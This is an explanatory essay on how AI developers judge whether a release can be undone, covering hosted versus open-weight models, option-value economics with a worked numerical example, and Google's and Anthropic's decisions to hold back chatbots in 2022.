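# Mistaking irreversible AI decisions for reversible ones, and the opposite error

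## Reversible decisions, irreversible decisions and the two errors

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly have to decide how careful to be before they launch a product, give a program control of someone's files or publish a finding. Many decide by asking whether they could undo the step afterwards. If so, they can move quickly and correct mistakes as they appear; otherwise, they should check first. This method depends on answering the question correctly, and developers can mistake an irreversible step for a reversible one or a reversible step for an irreversible one.

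Two withdrawals show how much AI releases can differ in reversibility. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers put a model called WizardLM 2 online for anyone to download, then deleted it a few hours later after realising that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people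 had downloaded the model and uploaded copies elsewhere, and nobody could remove it from the internet.

### Hosted models and open weights

The two companies had different powers because their models were in different places. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers a request. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or another provider. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the host can monitor, change or end their access. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for download and cannot take back.

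Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that governments commissioned, distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, data and code are all freely available. Until people can download the weights, the host can correct the model for every user at once. After that, the developer can publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it. Sites where people share code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can still delist a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that risks spread "irreversibly once weights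 are released" and that safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

The same model can be released both reversibly and irreversibly. In the autumn of 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model. It kept Gemma available to developers through a programming interface (Android Authority, 2025), although it could have ended that access too. But it could not recall copies of the weights. In a second letter, included in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2025), the senator objected that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications on platforms outside Google's control. Her wider charges against the company are open to dispute,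 but she was right that removing the model from AI Studio did nothing about the copies.

A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it only as long as the weights stay secret. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. After a successful theft, the developer would be unable to recall the copies, much as Microsoft was with WizardLM 2, even though no one had decided to publish the weights.

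### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Few decisions are wholly reversible or wholly irreversible. How reversible a decision is depends on how much it costs to restore the earlier state of affairs, how long that takes and how complete the result is. The Fable shutdown, which Anthropic could also undo, illustrates this. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted its controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models came back intact, but customers had already gone eighteen days without them.

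A step can be irreversible in practice because undoing it would cost too much. *Revisable by Design* (2026) presents a theory of how AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on software, accounts or other systems, can change course partway through a job. It classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the compensation would be prohibitively expensive. By that definition, the same action may be reversible for a large company but irreversible for a small one.

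On completeness, the most exacting standard comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who set three requirements for restoring a system exactly:

- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is acting must already have the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

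A public message that its author deletes fails only the last requirement, since its readers still know what was in it. Waghmare and Sufi also found that undoing an action can cause damage. In their tests with text files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original but erased whatever a colleague had legitimately written since. When exact restoration is impossible, it may still be possible to compensate, leaving a limited difference that the person in charge is willing to accept.

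People who apply such a standard carefully can still disagree about the result. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 with an AI's suggestions in front of him and rated 148. He agreed with the draft on 75, rated 67 harder to undo and only six easier. The exercise cannot settle which ratings were right, because Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved the AI's proposals in batches. But some of the disagreement came from assumptions that any developer has to make, for example about who might have seen a change and who has the authority to reverse it.

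### Three senses of "undo"

Part of the trouble is that "undo" can mean three different things. It can mean stopping, which ends further use of a system. It can mean recalling, which gets back what has already gone out, such as a set of weights, a stolen password or an embarrassing answer. It can also mean repairing, which remedies the harm by, for example, restoring lost data, correcting a falsehood or paying compensation. A developer that promises it can undo a launch has often thought only about stopping the system.

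| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping** | The host can switch the model off for everyone. | The developer can stop distributing the model; people with copies can carry on. |
| **Recalling** | The weights never left, but users may have saved or passed on the model's output. | Websites can delist copies; nobody can retrieve them all. |
| **Repairing** | Depends on the harm; the host's records may help to find the people affected. | Depends on the harm; the developer may not know who used the model, or for what. |

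The legal definitions are different. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, the "recall" of an AI system can mean getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or just disabling it. "Withdrawal" means keeping a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Anthropic recalled Fable 5 on 12 June by those definitions, and the company used that word itself, although in the narrower sense above it only stopped the model. Neither legal term covers repair, so a provider can complete a recall under the Act while leaving everything the system produced in place.

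### One-way and two-way doors

The best-known version of the question in business comes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, he called decisions that are consequential and irreversible, or nearly so, "one-way doors" or Type 1 decisions, and asked for slow and careful deliberation over them. He called most decisions "two-way doors", or Type 2, and said individuals or small groups should make them quickly, since they can reverse them if they dislike the result. He warned that organisations, as they grow, tend to apply the slow process to nearly everything and become timid and uninventive. In a footnote on the opposite habit, he wrote that companies that treat one-way doors lightly "go extinct before they get large", which he admitted also makes them hard to study. In the next year's letter, he advised making most decisions with about 70% of the information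 one would like to have, because a company that is good at correcting its course may lose less by being wrong than by being slow. His successor, Andy Jassy, has since treated the distinction as a matter of degree, describing a one-way door in an Amazon letter as one that is "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to walk back through. The door image has lasted better than the numbers, since statisticians already use "type I" and "type II" for false alarms and missed detections.

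### Why software engineers expect to fix things after launch

Bezos had good reason to think that most decisions are reversible, given what his company sold. In the 2015 letter, he reported that Amazon's cloud-computing business was adding functions almost daily across 70 services, with 722 significant new features that year, and that customers did not need to upgrade because the changes appeared automatically. When companies shipped software on discs, a fault stayed on each customer's machine until that customer installed a fix. When the software runs on the seller's computers, the seller can fix it there, and every customer gets the corrected version on their next visit.

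Software engineers built their working methods around being able to undo changes. They keep the previous version ready to restore, put new functions behind "feature flags" (switches that turn a function on or off without a new release), and try a change on a few users before giving it to the rest. Launching early and fixing later is rational in these conditions, because real use exposes faults that testing misses and each fault is easy to remove.

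However, these methods restore only the company's own system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that modify themselves, notes that a proper rollback may need the earlier configuration, the tool versions, the feature flags, and sometimes a saved copy of the agent's memory. If the agent has also written to other people's systems, its operators may need further transactions to offset the first ones. They cannot reverse some effects at all, and the paper recommends identifying those before switching the new version on. Engineers can roll back a hosted chatbot much like any other web service, but its users may already have acted on what it told them.

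### The two errors

The first error is underrating irreversibility, which means treating a decision as easy to undo when it is not. The second is overrating irreversibility, which means treating a decision as final when the developer could undo it without too much loss or effort. Both are factual mistakes about how reversible a decision is, and a bad outcome does not prove either. A developer that publishes weights knowing it cannot recall them, because it thinks the benefits are worth it, has not underrated irreversibility, even if the release goes badly. A developer that holds back a hosted product because people could get hurt in the first week has not necessarily overrated it.

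The reason to fear the first error is that whoever makes it loses the means to correct it. Trial and error depends on being able to stop the trial, but a developer cannot withdraw a model's published weights if it learns a month later that the model helps people do something dangerous. It therefore has to foresee the danger before release, which Bengio and colleagues point out is hard because capabilities develop unpredictably. They also note that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can build up to a large one over successive releases. A developer that waits keeps the choice open until it knows more, and economists call the value of keeping it open option value.

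People who fear the second error more point out that its harms are hard to see, because nobody can interview the people an unreleased product would have helped. A developer that holds back also learns nothing from real use and may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development is better and delay the larger danger, rest much of their argument on this. Anthropic made a narrower version of the case in June 2026. As the company understood it, the government had acted because of one limited way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that if this justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would in effect halt every new launch in the industry. The company was defending its own product, but its reasoning holds if, as it assumed, no developer can yet build safeguards that withstand every attack. Waiting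 also uses up time, which nobody can restore. *Revisable by Design* therefore leaves elapsed time out of its account of what an agent can roll back.

Governments face a similar pair of errors, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, because precautions can also be hard to undo. If they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

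### Irreversibility and severity

How long an effect lasts does not determine how bad it is. Waghmare and Sufi describe a database in which deleting a newly created table leaves an empty internal table behind. The database is not fully restored, but nobody is worse off. By contrast, if a faulty system stops a family's welfare payments for a month, the family may go hungry before the agency switches the system off and pays everything it owes. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat reversibility as a measure of severity, because an action that someone can compensate for later may still do serious harm first.

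Bezos combined severity with irreversibility when he defined one-way doors as "consequential and irreversible". His two categories leave out serious decisions that a company could reverse and trivial ones that it could not, so a manager who relies on them may rush the former and agonise over the latter. European legislators combined severity and irreversibility on purpose. When the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, it must weigh how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome, and under myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)* it may not count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This is useful as a legal rule because it stops a company from arguing that an injury hardly counts once it has healed. But a developer deciding whether to launch or wait needs to assess severity and reversibility separately. A small trial with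 close monitoring may be enough if the developer could stop a serious harm at once, but if the harm would be both serious and irreversible, the developer has to do the checking before release.

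## How to compare the cost of haste with the cost of waiting

After a developer has judged how bad a launch could be and how much of it it could undo, the developer still has to decide whether to launch or wait. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for forests and pollution, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how to choose between preserving and developing a piece of land when its future value is unknown. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated their model in its simplest form, which has two periods. The owner can develop the land in either period but cannot undo the development. At the start, the owner doesn't know the future value of either use, but learns it before the second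 period begins.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future value with its average and picks the action with the higher total. Fisher admits to having done this himself. The trouble is that an owner who has waited does not have to settle for the use that looked better on average, and can see how things turned out before choosing. If P and D are the second-period values of preserved and developed land, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, the ordinary method leaves out:

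option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Quasi-option value is the difference between what an owner can expect from learning first and then choosing, and what they can expect from choosing without that knowledge. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk. Arrow and Fisher gave it this name in 1974, though many economists now drop the "quasi". Claude Henry described the same effect in a separate paper that year.

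The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may or may not turn out to be precious. If it does, an owner who has waited keeps it and gets 320, instead of the 140 from clearing it. If it doesn't, the owner clears it and gets 140, whereas an owner who had promised at the outset to preserve it forever would get only 60.

Waiting has this value only if the owner learns something by it. Fisher points out that postponing the decision gains nothing if the uncertainty will be just as great next year. Option value is also not always large. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries.

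### When delay is irreversible too

Similarly, economists who study investment argue that a firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, and should count that lost chance as part of the cost of building. Robert Pindyck, who helped develop this theory, applied it to pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998). He pointed out that a government deciding whether to cut emissions faces two opposing kinds of irreversibility. It cannot recover the money spent on the cuts, which is a reason to wait, but it may also be unable to remove the pollution that builds up in the meantime, which is a reason to act.

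In one of his examples, ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year would cost $2 billion, and each ton already in the environment does $20 of damage a year. By the ordinary rule the government should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton, so it should act now. Pindyck's formula, which allows for uncertainty about future damage, doubles the threshold to $32, so the government should wait. He assumed that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If none did, the same formula would bring the threshold down to about $21, because each year of delay would then do permanent damage. (A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, corrects his solution for damage that rises with the square of the pollution, but confirms the simpler case used here.)

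The irreversibility of a step is therefore not enough to justify caution, since the alternative may be irreversible too. A company that holds back a useful medical product cannot later give it to patients who died in the meantime, and a developer that loses its lead may never regain it. In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means a longer wait, but only because he assumed that the government could recover none of its spending, an assumption he conceded might be extreme.

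### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers makes it possible to compare the two errors directly. Suppose that a launch earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the product is harmful, in which case it also does harm H in each period that it stays live. The developer learns the truth after the first period, whether or not it has launched. If H is 60, the choices work out as follows:

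- **Launching, if the developer can withdraw the product:** The first period is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 on average. In the second, there is a 90% chance that the product is harmless and earns another 10, which is worth 9. Otherwise the developer withdraws it and earns nothing. The total is 13.
- **Launching, if the developer cannot withdraw it:** Each period is worth 4, so the total is 8.
- **Waiting:** The developer earns nothing in the first period and launches in the second only if the product is harmless, which is worth 9.

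A developer that wrongly believes the launch is irreversible will wait and get 9 when it could have had 13. One that wrongly believes it is reversible will launch and get 8 when it could have had 9. Raising H to 90 makes the second error worse than the first.

| | H = 60 | H = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible launch** | 13 | 10 |
| **Irreversible launch** | 8 | 2 |
| **Waiting** | 9 | 9 |
| **Loss from overrating irreversibility** | 4 | 1 |
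| **Loss from underrating irreversibility** | 1 | 7 |

In this example, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would miss the option value of waiting. If the developer ignored what it was going to learn, it would value a launch in the second period at the average return, which is 4 when H is 60 and 1 when H is 90. Waiting is worth 9 in both cases, so the option value is 5 in the first and 8 in the second. A developer that left it out would wrongly go ahead with an irreversible launch in both cases.

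A launch is "reversible" here if the developer can stop the product after the first period, even if it cannot repair the harm done by then. Waiting is better if H is above 100, even when the launch is reversible, and launching is better if H is below 55, even when nobody can ever withdraw the product. The right decision depends on reversibility only when H is between 55 and 100, so a developer that is sure its product falls outside that range does not need to determine whether the launch is reversible.

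### How likely irreversibility has to be

A developer seldom knows for certain whether it could withdraw a product. Let q be the probability that it could not. When H is 60, irreversibility lowers the value of launching from 13 to 8, so a launch is worth 13 − 5q on average. This is more than the 9 from waiting if q is below 0.8. When H is 90, a launch is worth 10 − 8q on average, which is more than 9 only if q is below 0.125.

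The cutoff is the loss from overrating irreversibility divided by the sum of the two losses: 4/(4 + 1) in the first case and 1/(1 + 7) in the second. With the milder harm, the developer should launch even if it thinks the step is probably irreversible. With the more severe harm, a one-in-seven chance of being unable to withdraw is enough reason to wait.

Strictly, q is the probability that the developer could not withdraw the product *if it turned out to be harmful*, since nobody needs to withdraw a harmless one. This may differ from the probability that the developer could not withdraw a typical product. If people are especially keen to copy a model because it will do dangerous things, a developer that estimates q from its ordinary releases will underestimate it.

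Now suppose the developer also loses a lead worth 3 by waiting, which reduces the value of waiting from 9 to 6. When H is 90, launching is better as long as 10 − 8q is more than 6, so the cutoff for q rises from 0.125 to 0.5. When H is 60, the developer should launch even if the step is certainly irreversible, because launching is still worth 8. A fairly modest lead can therefore change the decision, so a company that wants to launch has a reason to exaggerate what it would lose by waiting.

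It also matters who loses the 3. The first developer would record the same loss whichever competitor takes the lead. If the competitor is equally careful, it may gain most of what the developer loses, and the public may be no worse off. If the competitor is reckless, the public could lose far more than 3.

### Learning before launch and learning by launching

So far, the developer has learned the truth after one period whether it launches or waits. Suppose instead that only real use can reveal whether the product is harmful. A developer that waits then learns nothing before the second period, so waiting is worth only the average return of 4 or 1. An irreversible launch is worth 8 or 2, which is better in both cases because waiting no longer has any option value and loses a period's earnings.

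In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) centres his case against slowing AI down on how society learns about harms. He distinguishes "lab learning", which takes time but needs no users, from learning through adoption. He argues that when society learns mainly through adoption, it should often adopt AI faster to discover any harms sooner, especially if it can reverse the decision later. This can hold even when the first period is likely to do more harm than good. In the worked example, a reversible launch loses money on average in the first period once H is above 100. But if the only alternative is never finding out, launching is still worthwhile until H reaches 190, because what the developer learns makes the second period safe.

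Gans reaches a more cautious result for irreversible adoption. He assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises in line with the scale of use, and that society cannot reduce adoption but can refuse to expand it. With H at 90, the best first step in his worked example is a launch at about 56% of full scale, which is worth roughly 3.5, compared with 2 for a full launch and 1 for waiting. This is a good argument for staged release, in which a developer gives access to a growing group of users and can stop between steps. It does not help a developer that is about to publish a model's weights, because publication makes them available to everyone at once.

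Developers learn from both testing and public use, since some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy that allows for this. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must try it in a "sandbox", a restricted trial, and then uses the trial's results to decide between public release and withdrawal. The paper finds that taxing harm would work less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what a developer really expects. A sandbox can restore the option value of waiting if the people in the trial run into the same problems as the public would.

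### How fast to adopt a technology that may be irreversible

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the question from one launch to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors can switch back at once, but others are stuck with the new technology and its damage. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there will not be one.

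In this model, a planner acting for society should move a sector to the new technology when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss depends on the product of the chance that a disaster arrives now, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage if it cannot. The case for delay comes entirely from irreversibility, because if every sector could always switch back, the loss would be zero and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

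In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial probability of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average and leave half of the sectors using the technology unable to switch back. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8%. The planner adopts the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage, and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

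A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. This is partly because faster growth makes a disaster worse, and partly because it puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The direction of the result deserves more trust than the 60-year figure, which comes from a growth rate of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%. As those two rates converge, the planner's adoption falls towards zero.

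Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. The same happens in the worked example if H is 90 but the developer would bear only half of it. The developer would then value an irreversible launch at 11 and waiting at 9, so it would launch, although the launch is worth only 2 to society as a whole. It would do so because other people would bear half the harm, not because it underrated irreversibility.

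The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Most importantly, it assumes that learning happens at a fixed pace however many sectors adopt the technology, an assumption Gans attacks. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they agree that adopting early in a few sectors might be a useful experiment. They also note that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse. The model understates the risk of reversible launches because it assumes that sectors able to switch back do so before suffering any damage, whereas a real product can hurt people before its developer notices. It also has one planner set the pace for everyone, so it leaves out one of the main costs of waiting, the rivalry that economists study in models of AI races.

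### Patches and pivots

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, examines the decision from a single company's perspective. He starts from a pattern in AI developers' product releases, in which a quiet spell is followed by a run of small updates, another quiet spell and then a major change. He divides the releases into "patches", which are cheap and easy to reverse, and "pivots", which cost more and are harder to reverse. Patches include price changes, faster response times and further training of an existing model, while a new base model is a pivot.

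In Buhai's model, the company privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, which drifts up and down at random. Outsiders see only the noisy results that the company chooses to publish, and a buyer adopts the product once its reputation is good enough. Because each release has a fixed cost, the company does not respond to every small movement. It patches only when the state falls to a lower limit and pivots only when it rises to an upper limit. Near either limit, it stops publishing results for a short, announced period. Buhai explains these quiet periods partly by option value, since a company that has not yet paid for a release can still choose when to make it.

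Buhai then considers companies with debt, whose shareholders may time a release badly for the company as a whole. He shows that the resulting loss cannot exceed the expected cost, discounted to the present, of making the hardest-to-reverse change after creditors have taken over. If a new owner could make the same patch for free, debt does not affect when a solvent company patches and can distort only its pivots. He recommends that regulators certify products whose makers can show they can roll changes back, and that lenders give such companies more time before forcing a default.

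The distinction between patches and pivots is useful because it discourages a company from putting every update through the same slow review. But "reversibility" in this model measures only what a new owner would pay to change the product after a default, not whether users could recover from what the product did to them. When Buhai adds up the benefits of a policy, he counts only the company and its buyers, so he leaves out harm to anyone else. A round of further training counts as a patch even if it changes how a chatbot treats millions of people, so a company that took the label as a measure of safety would underestimate irreversibility.

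The company in Buhai's theory also has no competitors, so it cannot lose a lead by waiting. He leaves rivalry between firms to later work. He proposes tests of the theory, such as checking whether companies publish fewer results just before a major release, but has not yet run them.

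## Google and Anthropic hold back their chatbots, 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic had already built comparable chatbots but had not released them to the public. Google had LaMDA, which outsiders could try only in limited demonstrations, and Anthropic had the first version of Claude. Both companies would have hosted their models, so they could have switched them off if a launch went badly. But they had different reasons for waiting, and neither said it was afraid of being unable to withdraw its chatbot. It therefore does not follow that they overrated irreversibility and lost the chatbot market as a result.

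### Google's reasons

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and worked at Google while it was developing the chatbot LaMDA, has called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he says about half the people at Google thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would damage the company's search business. The other half thought it was the future of search but could not get permission to launch it. Suleyman had wanted to launch LaMDA and now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, but his account fits what Google's managers told their staff.

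About a week after ChatGPT's release, a Google employee asked at a company-wide meeting whether it was a "missed opportunity" for Google, given how long the company had had LaMDA. Entrepreneur reported that Jeff Dean, Google's AI head, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared that people who saw a Google chatbot spread falsehoods would also stop trusting Google's search results. Dean also mentioned bias, toxic output and safety.

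Google had already taken a small step towards a public release in August 2022, when it began letting people try LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, an app that confined them to a few structured scenarios. Google could not learn from this limited staged release what millions of people would do with a chatbot that answered anything. Pichai has since said that, if OpenAI had not gone first, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. He gave the same reason for waiting as in 2022, that the product still had many faults and people would not have accepted it from Google (quoted in Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

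Google could have shut down LaMDA in an afternoon, but it doubted that it could repair the damage to users' trust. Later events suggest that it was too pessimistic. As Goldman recounts, Google faced a backlash over inaccurate images and text from its Gemini models, and its AI-written search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. Its managers had feared this kind of embarrassment, yet Gemini had 650 million monthly users by October 2025. However, by the time Google made these mistakes, OpenAI had accustomed the public to chatbots that make things up. People might have been less forgiving in 2022 if Google had been the first to offer them one.

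Google also had a reason to wait that had little to do with reversibility. A good chatbot might have drawn people away from the search pages where Google sold advertising, and a company can be slow to compete with its own products.

### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. The company had roughly 50 employees when it finished training Claude. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It tried to be careful even about demonstrating them. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said Anthropic had worried that a launch would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely.

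If Anthropic feared starting a race, being able to switch Claude off was of little use, because competitors would still have known what the chatbot could do and how many people wanted one. Similarly, OpenAI could have closed ChatGPT after it became popular, but Google would still have known about its success. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right that the most important effect of a launch would be irreversible. Its assumption that it could prevent that effect was less sound, since it takes only one company to start a race and Amodei himself says that a couple of others could already see how powerful the models were.

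Holding back also preserved option value, because Anthropic could still release Claude whenever it liked and gave up only the chance to be first. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Both companies' explanations call for some caution because they date from after ChatGPT's launch. Google's managers were answering worried employees, and Anthropic's restraint had already helped its reputation by the time Amodei discussed it with journalists. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 magazine profile, that many people who work on AI safety took Anthropic's decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim.

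### What the delay cost

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days, which OpenAI had not expected. John Schulman, one of the company's founders, recalled that he had expected it to find a following but not to become so popular with the general public (quoted in Willison, 2025). If OpenAI did not foresee this, Google and Anthropic could hardly have known how much they stood to lose by waiting a few months.

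Within weeks, Google's leadership declared a "code red", as Hemmadi (2022) noted that December in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019, came back to review its plans. Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin* describes ChatGPT as perhaps the first notable threat in decades to a search business worth $149 billion. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA. One of its first advertisements showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google had waited to avoid an embarrassing launch, but its rush to catch up led to one. A company that waits may lose control of when it launches, a risk that the simple models of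 option value leave out.

Amodei has called Anthropic's decision "very commercially expensive" and said that the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that it likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a 2024 interview with Perrigo, Amodei suspected that he had done the right thing but thought it was "not totally clear-cut". Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two prisoners do best overall if both stay silent, but each can do better individually by betraying the other. A developer that holds back while its rival launches is like the prisoner who stays silent and gets the longer sentence.

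These losses fell mainly on the two companies and their shareholders, and OpenAI gained much of what they lost. The public waited some months longer for a useful product. It also learned later what chatbots were like, and Gans emphasises this second delay. Perrigo observes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years, and by July 2023 Amodei was testifying about them to US senators. An earlier launch might have brought that attention sooner.

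### Whether Anthropic's restraint delayed anyone

Amodei believes that the world "probably" gained a few months from Anthropic's decision. The main evidence against him is Reuters reporting carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*. OpenAI was already developing a "super-assistant", which its managers had at one point considered releasing in March 2023 with the model GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as they could. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Reuters attributes this to four people familiar with the matter.

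Some people concerned with AI safety had suspected for some time that OpenAI hurried because its staff had seen or heard about Claude, in which case keeping Claude private had done little to prevent a race. Others replied that OpenAI had made its own decision to launch and that Anthropic deserved credit for passing up the publicity. The Reuters account supports the suspicion, but it relies on unnamed sources and describes rumours, not a demonstration of the model.

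How much this damages Amodei's claim depends on the alternative to which Anthropic's decision is compared. If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have kept to the March date, so Claude's existence may have brought ChatGPT forward by three or four months. But Amodei is comparing what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had built Claude and launched it. By Perrigo's dating, that launch could have come about three months before ChatGPT, or earlier if Claude was ready in the spring. If it had set off the same rush, holding back did gain the world a few months, even though word of Claude got out. It would be much harder to argue that Anthropic's work as a whole slowed the industry in 2022.

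A launch by a little-known company of 50 people might not have set off the same rush. The value of the extra months is also unclear. Anthropic spent them on safety research, but other developers could not have planned to do the same, because they did not know they had the extra time.

The leak also points to a weakness in holding back privately, which is that it gives rivals no reason to do the same. According to Reuters, Altman heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot, but not that it had decided to hold it back. He might have rushed even if he had known.

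### Technical standing and revenue

Both companies have since caught up with OpenAI technically. Anthropic's Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model then available to the public, according to Perrigo. The Information reported that OpenAI's internal tests that autumn showed a Claude model ahead of OpenAI's at programming. Reuters estimates that Anthropic took longer to catch up, about three years, until an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, put it ahead of OpenAI in late 2025.

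Google took about as long. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3, which did very well in tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and put it into its search engine and other products the same day. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red", as Google had done three years earlier. According to Goldman, he told employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that the company would postpone other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve the chatbot.

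A technical lead now rarely lasts long. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Gemini 3 beat the existing Claude models on some programming and reasoning tasks, but that Claude 4.5 Opus put Anthropic back on top of most rankings before the end of the month. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters in 2026 that whenever Anthropic or OpenAI releases something, people bet that the other will follow soon.

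Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

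OpenAI disputes the comparison. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including the share it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, whereas OpenAI counts only what remains after paying Microsoft. This makes Anthropic look larger, but the difference in method would have to account for nearly two-fifths of the summer figure to close the gap. Anthropic also lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November (Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*), which suggests that the 2022 decision did it no lasting financial harm.

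### Consumer habit and brand

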